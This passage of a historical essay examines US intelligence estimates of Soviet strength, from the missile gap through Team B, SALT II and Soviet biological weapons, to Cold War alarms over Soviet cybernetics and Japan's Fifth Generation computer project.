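The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The missile gap had overshadowed this threat, and the agencies admitted that Moscow seemed to want a larger medium-range force than they had supposed. As with bombers, they had overestimated Soviet interest in striking North America and underestimated Soviet interest in striking neighboring countries. American estimates of ICBMs were not always too high, either.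 Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap, which lasted about three years, had obscured a much longer period in which the United States underestimated Soviet deployments.

### The missile gap in politics

Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, the first recorded use of the phrase. Eisenhower's own officials then lent it support. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told senators early in 1959 that the Soviet Union might soon lead by 3 to 1 in operational ICBMs, only days after he had insisted that there was no gap. The administration argued that bombers, aircraft carriers and submarines would deter an attack until the United States caught up.

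In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop cited classified intelligence that the Soviet Union could have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones. Four months later the Air Force, the most alarmed of the agencies, forecast 800 Soviet ICBMs for the same year, including missiles held in reserve. Alsop's figure was higher than even experts with a stake in the issue were defending.

When the official forecast of Soviet missile strength fell in early 1960, critics took this as evidence of a cover-up. McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Opening a hearing with Dulles as the main witness, Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Symington accused the administration of manipulating the estimate. Dulles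 replied, correctly, that the agencies had new evidence as well as a new method. But the administration could not show that evidence, which made it hard to prove its good faith in an election year.

In August 1958 Symington gave Eisenhower a letter warning that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missiles. Eisenhower answered that Symington's informants could not know everything that senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2, or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests. He had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him more skeptical of the missile gap.

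Secrecy prevented Eisenhower from explaining his doubts about the gap, but he had no proof that it was false. Popular accounts are wrong to say that he had proof and withheld it to protect the U-2. The planes had photographed too little, and his own agencies still expected a Soviet lead. The February 1960 forecast of 140–200 Soviet launchers was roughly two to three times the 65 Atlas missiles that the United States had planned, in late 1957, to have in 1961. Protecting the U-2 also explains less about his silence in the last months of the campaign, because the plane was public knowledge after May 1960.

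Dulles briefed Kennedy in July 1960, and Day confirms in *Of myths and missiles* that they discussed the missile gap. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department, because the CIA assessed foreign forces and did not compare them with American ones. Kennedy could have learned that the agencies disagreed and that nobody had found a Soviet launch site outside the test range, but no one in Washington knew that the Soviet Union had four launchers.

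Kennedy sometimes hedged. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as wishing to avoid "the conflicting claims and confusions over dates and numbers". But he kept campaigning on the missile gap after the briefing, and he did not tell voters how uncertain the evidence was. He used intelligence selectively, though this falls short of knowingly repeating a falsehood.

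The historian Christopher Preble thinks Kennedy owed his victory largely to fears of Soviet strategic superiority. Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive. Many voters had other complaints about Eisenhower's foreign policy. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* mentions doubts about Eisenhower's efforts to stop Communism outside Europe.

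After the election Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to both Eisenhower and Kennedy, told Kennedy that the gap was a fiction. Kennedy swore, reportedly more in anger than in relief. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, went through the Corona photographs with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. At his first meeting with the Pentagon press, in early February 1961, McNamara said that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one it favored the United States. He was correct, but the official estimate had not yet reached that conclusion. About a week later Kent was still writing that the agencies did not know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had.

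### Did the gap produce the Minuteman force?

The United States later deployed 1,000 Minutemen, solid-fueled ICBMs that crews could launch from underground silos within minutes. Preble argues that the Kennedy administration kept the myth alive to justify a military buildup. Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two supplements that together raised the defense budget by more than 15 percent. Some of the extra money went to conventional forces because of a crisis over Berlin, so the total overstates the effect of missile fears. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, who had led the Senate inquiry, said that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be "way off" and that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

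Kennedy's campaign was probably not solely responsible for the Minuteman buildup. By early 1959, Eisenhower's Pentagon was already planning to put Minutemen in hundreds of silos by around 1964, according to Time's *Atlas at the Gap*. But the officials who made this plan presented it as the way to close the missile gap, so the false forecast had already been made.

According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, officials set the final size of the US ICBM force at 1,200 at a meeting in November 1961, two months after the intelligence agencies had corrected their estimate. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had asked whether the United States was aiming too high because of an exaggerated National Intelligence Estimate, and whether its program might encourage a Soviet buildup, but he had little effect.

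The corrected estimate could hardly have justified the American plan for 1,200 missiles. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have at most 125 launchers in mid-1963 and thought it could then add up to 150 a year. At that pace it would have had at most 575 in mid-1966, less than half the number the United States planned. The decision looks more like the result of bargaining than of a calculation of future Soviet forces. The commander of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minutemen, according to the writer John Gresham, and 1,200 looked restrained by comparison.

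The missile gap therefore probably explains why the program was large and fast, but not its exact size. It had created budgets, contracts and expectations that outlasted the estimate they were based on. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a study of how the mistake had happened.

### Did the end of the gap push Khrushchev toward Cuba?

Four days after the September 1961 estimate, Alsop published its main finding. In October Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States had a far stronger nuclear force than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev decided the following spring to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which led to the crisis of October 1962.

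The disclosure gave Khrushchev a motive to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could not reach the United States from Soviet territory but could hit Washington from Cuba. In mid-1962 it had 38 ICBM launchers, and the plan called for about 40 launchers in Cuba. Khrushchev could therefore roughly double the number of missiles aimed at American cities without waiting for the new ICBMs.

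The historian John Lewis Gaddis, quoted by History News Network, suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may go back to Kennedy's posturing during and after the 1960 campaign. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) also rejects the version the Kennedy administration gave the press, and puts much of the blame on America's nuclear advantage and its missiles in Turkey.

Khrushchev later wrote that he had mainly wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. Historians who accept this explanation can point out that Cuba would have been in danger even without a missile gap. But deterring a landing did not require 40 launchers for missiles that could reach far beyond Cuba. Khrushchev admitted that he had also wanted to improve the balance of power, and the size of the deployment suggests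 that this mattered a good deal.

Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had. After the disclosure in the autumn of 1961, Americans knew it too, and he could no longer rely on boasting.

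## Team B and the SALT II treaty, 1974–1980

In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union built the missile force that Khrushchev had falsely claimed to have. American intelligence agencies, after four years of forecasting too many Soviet ICBMs, began forecasting too few. In October 1964 they expected 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, whose forecasts had been the highest during the missile gap, expected no more than 900.

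The table compares forecasts with the actual force. The figures come from Raymond Garthoff, a former estimator who wrote the CIA's history of its military forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
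| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the agencies now underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the previous decade. They assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles would have provided. In doing so, they credited Soviet leaders with an American theory of deterrence that American leaders did not follow themselves. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, but it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. An analyst who expected Moscow to copy Washington would have come much closer to the actual number.

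### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter published 51 forecasts of the number of Soviet missiles and bombers that defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. Each forecast was a range. The bottom of the range never exceeded the actual number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the top reached it only nine times.

For ICBMs, the midpoint averaged 67 percent of the true number. That figure overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because many of the missiles they predicted already existed or were under construction. When Wohlstetter counted only the additional missiles, he found that the Soviet Union had built about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints implied. He used the secretaries' figures because officials relied on them to justify budgets. One secretary had also said that the top of his range was higher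 than anything in the National Intelligence Estimates, so those estimates were unlikely to be more accurate.

Wohlstetter attacked the theory that Americans always exaggerate the Soviet threat, build too much in response and so drive the arms race. He also denied that exaggeration must lead to more weapons. For example, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had argued against a large missile defense because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it with more missiles, so a higher estimate of the future Soviet force made the defense look more futile.

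Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in a 1975 essay, "Apes on a Treadmill". He thought both countries were building weapons that neither needed, and he wanted the United States to hold back some programs and see whether Moscow did the same. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits the exchange with influencing policy for decades. But Warnke's proposal was mostly about what to do next, and it could make sense even if Wohlstetter's figures were right.

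The figures are limited because they begin in 1962, just after the bomber and missile gaps, and leave out warheads and defenses. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but it never came close and in 1974 agreed to a limit of 100. American officials had used the prospect of such defenses to justify putting several warheads on each missile, so this overestimate contributed to the arms competition. The 51 forecasts also overlapped, and one false assumption about Soviet aims could have made most of them wrong. Wohlstetter disproved the claim that Americans always overestimate without establishing that they usually underestimate.

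### The outsiders and their charge

His article encouraged critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow through trade and arms control. Some of them sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, and wanted a rival panel to challenge the intelligence agencies' estimates. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

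The board and Bush set up three panels. One studied missile accuracy, another air defense, and the third Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, which was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report in 1957, and Paul Wolfowitz, who was later deputy defense secretary when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

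Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately chosen members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The members had about twelve weeks to work through the agencies' classified data. They were to decide whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies' estimates suggested. A panel of pessimists was likely to find such a case, and nobody appointed a panel to look for evidence that Soviet aims were less threatening. Joshua Rovner calls this indirect politicization, because the administration left the exercise to people who had already taken a public position.

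Team B's central charge was that American analysts engaged in mirror imaging, which it called "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. Most Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they saw nuclear weapons as useful only for deterrence, and analysts assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Team B argued that Soviet leaders treated nuclear weapons as one more instrument of policy and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought that they had been cautious because they were weak, that they would take more risks as they grew stronger, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

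Earlier critics had accused the agencies of mirror imaging when estimates were too high, but Team B used the same charge to argue that the estimates were too low. The charge fairly described the forecasts of the 1960s. Team B also objected that since 1970 the main estimate had left out bombers and missiles aimed at Europe and China, because it followed the Pentagon's way of classifying American forces. The agencies had undervalued such forces since the 1950s, and Soviet deployment of the SS-20, a new missile aimed mainly at Europe, soon showed the complaint was justified.

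The agencies accepted part of the argument about doctrine. In their own January 1977 estimate, also called *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, they agreed that the Soviets had not accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safer if both can destroy the other. The armed services believed Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, but the State Department doubted that those leaders saw victory as a practical goal. Garthoff, writing after the Cold War, found no evidence that Soviet leaders had ever been confident of winning.

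Team B's inference from Soviet war plans to Soviet intentions was weaker. Generals normally plan to win a war if one comes, even if their government is desperate to avoid it. American planners did the same, and Team B itself noted that the ability to destroy Soviet cities was only one of several requirements for American forces. Ten years later, Pipes opened *Team B*, his defense of the exercise, with an American official's remark that anyone in his position who failed to prepare to prevail in a nuclear war should be impeached. Pipes cited the remark as a sign that American doctrine had changed, but a Soviet marshal could also have said this without wanting a war.

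### What became of Team B's claims

The Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfire bombers in operational units in 1976. Team B expected perhaps 500 by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. Its forecast implied that Soviet factories would build about 67 a year, more than twice the actual rate of about 30.

CIA analysts and Team B also disagreed about the purpose of the Backfire bomber. The analysts thought it was for targets in Europe and China, while Team B pointed out that it could refuel in flight and might therefore attack the United States. Team B noted that the US Air Force planned to refuel the FB-111, which had a similarly limited range, on missions to the Soviet Union. But this argument was itself mirror imaging, and the Soviet Union had few tankers. US intelligence agencies had made a similar mistake in 1954, when they forecast that the Soviets would have 850 tankers by 1959. The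 Soviets never acquired more than about 70. In the end, the Soviet Union deployed the Backfire mainly for missions closer to home.

In its most notorious argument, Team B suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed a system for detecting American missile submarines without relying on sound, and that American intelligence had missed it. The submarines were hard to find, and the Soviets were spending heavily on research into such systems, but American intelligence agencies saw little chance of success within ten years. Team B found it "difficult to understand" that so much research had not yet produced a working system.

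Failure to find a weapon is not normally evidence that it exists. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the Soviet Union has a working system, and American intelligence would detect such a system half the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about one in nineteen (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the chance would stay at one in ten. It would rise only if analysts were less likely to find signs of a system when one existed than when none did.

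Team B wrote only that the Soviets "could" have deployed something, although critics sometimes describe the team as treating the missing evidence as proof. The team had reason to warn against dismissing research that Americans poorly understood, but it gave too little weight to the ordinary explanation that the research had failed. In 1981 CIA analysts described Soviet defenses against missile submarines as poor, because Soviet forces could not locate the submarines in the open ocean.

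Team B also saw no reason to doubt that Soviet civil defense could hold casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level. Soviet planners hoped to lose fewer than 10 million people. The CIA reported in 1981 that the program could protect nearly all political leaders and most key workers, but only about a tenth of other city residents. The rest would have had to evacuate, and the analysts still expected an American counterattack to kill most of the country's people and destroy most of its industry.

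Team B's argument about the Soviet economy started from a real intelligence failure. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and the intelligence agencies had recently accepted that they had been wrong for a decade. Team B concluded that civilian needs did not limit Soviet spending on strategic weapons and probably would not in future. But the agencies already counted most of the weapons by satellite, so the higher figure mainly meant that each weapon cost more than they had thought and that the burden on the economy was heavier. Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years.

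Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He was on the other side of the argument, having served on the American delegation to the first arms talks with Moscow. His verdict is too sweeping, because the team got some things right about medium-range forces and past forecasts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* was more measured. The senators considered outside review legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, but thought the exercise suffered because the team's members came from one segment of opinion and spent much of their time attacking old estimates.

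### The estimates were already too high

The agencies were already overestimating an important part of the Soviet program when Team B accused them of complacency. A CIA review of April 1989 found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would replace its old missiles and bombers. In 1975 the agencies predicted that over 90 percent of the force would be new by 1985, but less than 60 percent was. Of 17 weapons whose arrival they had forecast since 1970, ten came later than predicted, six on time and one early.

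Analysts failed to predict the rapid Soviet buildup of the late 1960s and then based later forecasts on its pace, which the Soviet Union never matched again. Their forecasts of total warheads looked better than the assumptions behind them because two errors canceled out in the mid-1970s. Analysts expected new missiles too soon but assumed that submarine missiles would carry only about half as many warheads as they actually did.

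The overestimates began two years before Team B met, so Team B did not cause them. It also missed them, because its historical review looked for cases in which the agencies had been too optimistic.

Team B's effect on later estimates is disputed. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small and that new evidence explains most of the changes, though he concedes that the CIA became more equivocal about Soviet aims. Rovner believes Team B strongly influenced the estimate of December 1976. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and warns that mirror imaging still distorts American assessments of adversaries. A CIA draft, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to revere Team B's report, discard it or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

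### The fight over SALT II

Team B had more influence outside the intelligence agencies than inside them. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press soon after Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the published versions were garbled and one-sided, and nobody established who was responsible for the leak.

That same month, Nitze, Pipes and other opponents of détente launched the Committee on the Present Danger, a campaigning group that warned of a Soviet drive for superiority. When Carter chose Warnke as his chief arms negotiator in 1977, Nitze testified against him. The Senate confirmed Warnke by 58 votes to 40, short of the two-thirds a treaty would need.

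Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and to 820 ICBMs with multiple warheads. Each ICBM could have carried at most ten warheads, so those 820 could have carried at most 8,200. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites American projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. As late as 1990, the Soviet Union had only 10,700 strategic warheads, including those on submarines and bombers.

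Opponents could answer that 8,200 was still too many, since the United States had about 1,050 ICBM silos and two accurate warheads for each would take only about 2,100. This was the argument for a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike might destroy most American land-based missiles. The argument depended on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated that accuracy and that the window never existed. Even a successful strike would have left American submarines at sea.

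The Backfire was also an issue because the treaty did not count it as a heavy bomber. Brezhnev separately assured Carter that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year, and the 235 Backfires it had in 1984 are consistent with that promise. Team B had expected arms control agreements to constrain Moscow only where they did not interfere with its goals, but the CIA found in its 1989 review that the Soviets had slowed some weapons programs to stay within treaty limits.

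Before SALT II was signed, The New York Review of Books laid out three choices for Americans: accept the spirit of the treaty and add few weapons, sign it and build everything it allowed, or reject it and seek superiority. Carter moved toward building more when he approved the MX, a new ICBM, shortly before signing, partly to win over skeptical senators. By 1981, CIA analysts reported that Soviet planners saw the MX as a threat to their land-based missiles, which carried nearly three-quarters of their intercontinental warheads, and as a reason to keep developing new weapons.

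Another alarm delayed the Senate debate. In late August 1979, American officials announced that they had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Several senators demanded its removal before they would consider the treaty, but dropped the demand when it emerged that Soviet troops had been there since 1962. In November, the Foreign Relations Committee endorsed SALT II by nine votes to six, less than the two-thirds majority the treaty would need in the full Senate. In December, the Armed Services Committee adopted a hostile report by ten votes to none, with seven members abstaining.

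Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days later. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. The invasion was the immediate cause, and no president could easily have won 67 votes for an agreement with Moscow that winter. But the committee votes suggest that the treaty was already in trouble. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought it was lost earlier, when Moscow sent arms and Cuban troops to Ethiopia in 1977–78.

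These causes probably combined. The campaign against SALT II made the treaty controversial and delayed it, so the Senate still hadn't voted when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It is impossible to measure how much Team B contributed, since the Committee on the Present Danger would have opposed the treaty anyway and real Soviet actions gave it plenty of arguments.

The invasion of Afghanistan also seemed to confirm Team B's prediction that a stronger Soviet Union would take more risks, but Politburo records support a more defensive explanation. Soviet leaders had refused to send combat troops in March 1979 and changed their minds because they feared losing a communist government on their border. Some historians add that by December SALT II looked likely to fail and NATO had just decided to put new missiles in Europe, so Moscow had less to lose by offending Washington. If so, the fight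 over the treaty may have removed one small restraint on the invasion, which then ended the treaty's chances of ratification. Both countries largely observed the SALT II limits until 1986 even though the treaty never took effect.

### The weapons program that Moscow hid

The suspicious reading was right about biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union then expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

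In April 1979, two months before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so publicly in March 1980. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and some other Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk to check it. The researchers plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory.

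Even people who suspected that the Soviet biological weapons program existed had underestimated it. Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon had ended the American program. They assumed the Americans were cheating too, and used this to justify their own work.

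None of Team B's ten papers on Soviet weapons dealt with biological weapons, so the team cannot take credit for the suspicions about them that proved correct. Such suspicions were also sometimes wrong. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins that fell as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and others found that samples were largely pollen in bee droppings.

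Moscow could also break the biological convention undetected more easily than it could the SALT limits. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union mostly kept to those limits. The biological convention had no inspections, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

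## Warnings about Soviet cybernetics and Japanese AI, 1961–1992

American analysts misjudged the Soviet Union's plans for computers as well as its hidden biological weapons, even though Soviet scientists publicized the computer plans. In October 1961 a group of Soviet mathematicians, economists and computer specialists published a collection of papers, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. The historian Gerovitch notes in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that it came out just in time for a Communist Party congress. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, was the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. Its Soviet enthusiasts wanted computer centers across the country to gather figures from factories and correct the economic plan continuously, much as a thermostat controls a furnace.

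Until 1954 the Soviet press called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) describes how it won official favor in the decade after Stalin's death. Scientists then used the name to protect work in subjects that Stalin had suppressed. Genetics, for example, became "biological cybernetics", according to *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015). Much of what Soviet scientists called cybernetics therefore had little to do with running the economy by computer, and an outsider who counted everything under that name would overestimate the effort to do so.

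### John Ford's warning

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, as Gerovitch recounts in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). On October 15, 1962, the branch's head, John Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the home of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, until news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had no official position on the subject. He warned that the Soviet bloc had a program to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy".

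During the missile crisis, Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy. Schlesinger wrote that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a new production technology in which "self-teaching computers" managed whole industries. If Americans continued to neglect cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". In November President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner, who had once told the president that the missile gap was a fiction, assembled a panel of leading scientists and economists.

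One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, had already found the flaw in Ford's comparison. He thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research that American corporations were collectively doing. The United States had no national program because its companies did this work separately. Baltic Worlds presents this as part of the panel's evaluation, but Arrow made the point in a letter dated November 1, 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for a panel.

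The panel met during 1963 and stopped after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part, recalled in a memoir almost thirty years later that it dismissed the CIA's document as a "fairy story". He joked that the members had been too honest, since a real Soviet threat would have brought their own field all the money it could use. Despite the memoir's late date, the judgment is more credible because it went against the panel members' interests, whereas Air Force officers had exaggerated the Soviet bomber and missile threats when doing so served theirs.

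Wiesner went to the Soviet Union in 1964 to see the results of what he called the "cybernetics binge", and the only modern automated plant he could find was one that bottled champagne.

### What the Soviet Union had and what the CIA saw

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed the most ambitious plan, a national network later known as OGAS. It would have one center in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local terminals, all communicating over telephone lines. Glushkov expected it to take thirty years, according to Peters, whom P2P Foundation's *OGAS* quotes.

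American analysts thought the Soviet computer network was much further along than it was. In 1964 the CIA reported that a site had been chosen for the Moscow center and that architects were drawing up plans. The institute responsible for developing the system had only a few rooms and no computer. Another CIA report expected regional centers to be linked by 1967. The institute got its first computer that year and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of that computer and one in Leningrad. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States.

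Gerovitch concludes that CIA analysts "wildly overestimated" the threat and mistook scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. The declassified papers are more cautious than this suggests. The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) called the national network the most significant application under discussion, but placed it "at an early stage". It also predicted that the BESM-6, the best new Soviet computer, would not be widely available for some years.

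The 1966 paper was weak because of what the analysts counted. They reported that the number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in a year, with new ones in six cities. But by their own account, the institutes in Yerevan and Baku were reorganized computer centers, and the one in Leningrad was for social research. They also counted more than 100 computer centers that they had not seen before and suggested that some might join the network. According to Baltic Worlds, such centers rarely had more than one machine and were not connected to anything.

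In 1964 the CIA assessed Soviet research on artificial intelligence, mainly from published papers. Its analysts judged the work about as advanced as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. They based this partly on official support for the field, and they took the unusual freedom of debate among Soviet researchers as a sign of how much the government valued it. They thought Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theories were ready.

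The report's predictions were largely right about Soviet theory and wrong about equipment. It predicted significant theoretical achievements within five years, and in 1968 two Moscow researchers, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, published results that became a foundation of the modern theory of machine learning. Published papers were good evidence of what Soviet mathematicians could prove, but not of what Soviet factories could make or ministries would agree to.

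The network failed mainly because of the ministries. When civilian economists asked the Ministry of Defense to share the network it was building, officials replied that they already had all the money they wanted and that cooperation would put it at risk. Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo on October 1, 1970, but the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. The leaders refused to fund the full system and supported only local ones. Holland (1971), a RAND review in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 1, No. 3*, reported a lack of progress on the national network. Each ministry built its own system, and these systems were incompatible.

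American analysts knew how hard it was to get the Army, Navy and Air Force to agree, but the 1964 paper on artificial intelligence described the Soviet system as "relatively monolithic". The analysts expected Soviet leaders to carry out a plan because those leaders had announced it. This was almost the reverse of mirror imaging, in which analysts assume that a rival behaves as their own side does.

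### Did the scare help to create the internet?

In 1963, soon after Ford's warning, the Information Processing Techniques Office, part of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), began to fund computer science and artificial intelligence generously. Its head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had worked closely with two members of Wiesner's panel and divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office. Licklider's office at ARPA later created ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. Gerovitch argues that the scare focused American science officials' attention on how people and computers could work together.

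The connections are real, but the dates make a large effect unlikely. Licklider had published his vision of linked "thinking centers" in 1960, and ARPA hired him before Ford gave his briefing. The agency grew out of the alarm over Sputnik, which was a real Soviet achievement. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, when Robert Taylor, a later head of Licklider's office, won $1 million for ARPANET, he wanted to let incompatible machines communicate and to stop laboratories from duplicating work. *ARPANET Part 1* (2019) finds no real military justification for the project.

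Peters has given different impressions of whether competition with the Soviets shaped ARPANET. The opening of his CIRSD essay, *The Soviet InterNyet*, describes ARPANET as a way to get ahead of the Soviets and keep computers communicating after a nuclear attack. But when an interviewer asked whether OGAS had affected ARPANET, he answered "not at all", to the best of his knowledge. He thinks any influence ran the other way, because the Politburo reviewed Glushkov's plan in 1970 partly to find a response to ARPANET. The American lead was real and got the plan a hearing in Moscow, but Glushkov still did not get the money for it.

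The scare also did some damage. It associated cybernetics with communism, and American agencies became reluctant to fund research under that name.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japanese researchers invited foreign colleagues to Tokyo and presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their electronics, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips, but the new machines were meant to reason. In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened an institute for the ten-year project. Kazuhiro Fuchi directed it, with about forty young researchers, most of them on loan from electronics companies.

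The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Tokyo is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, for instance, it can infer that Tokyo is in Asia. Existing computers could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second. The planners hoped to reach 100 million to a billion by running many processors at once. Their early plans also included conversation in ordinary language and a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy.

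Japan had a strong record in hardware but had done much less in artificial intelligence. Its companies were already outselling American ones in the newest memory chips, and the same ministry had organized a successful joint program on chips in the late 1970s. Many Western observers inferred that the ministry could repeat its success. But the chip program had improved a product that engineers already knew how to make, whereas Fuchi's researchers had to make discoveries on a schedule.

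Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the best-known version of the argument in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. They believed that machines that process knowledge would become a main source of national wealth and power, and that Japan had a plan to lead the field while the United States had none. Ford had drawn the same contrast in 1962. They called for a large national effort. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if the government listened. The book discussed the Japanese project's weaknesses, including its dependence on breakthroughs. The project was real, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck overestimated how much it would achieve.

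By 1992 the Japanese government had spent more than $400 million on the project. The researchers had built parallel machines that made over 100 million inferences a second, which met the lower end of their target, and had written programs for proving theorems and analyzing genetic sequences. They had no general translator and no computer that could hold a conversation. Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in the machines, because ordinary workstations had become so much faster that special hardware for logic was hard to justify. That June the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

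### What the West bought in response

Officials and executives used the Japanese project to justify three large programs. The sums are approximate.

| Program | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | over $400 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| MCC (US companies) | from 1983 | about $60 million a year at its height |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983–1988 | £350 million, or about $500 million |

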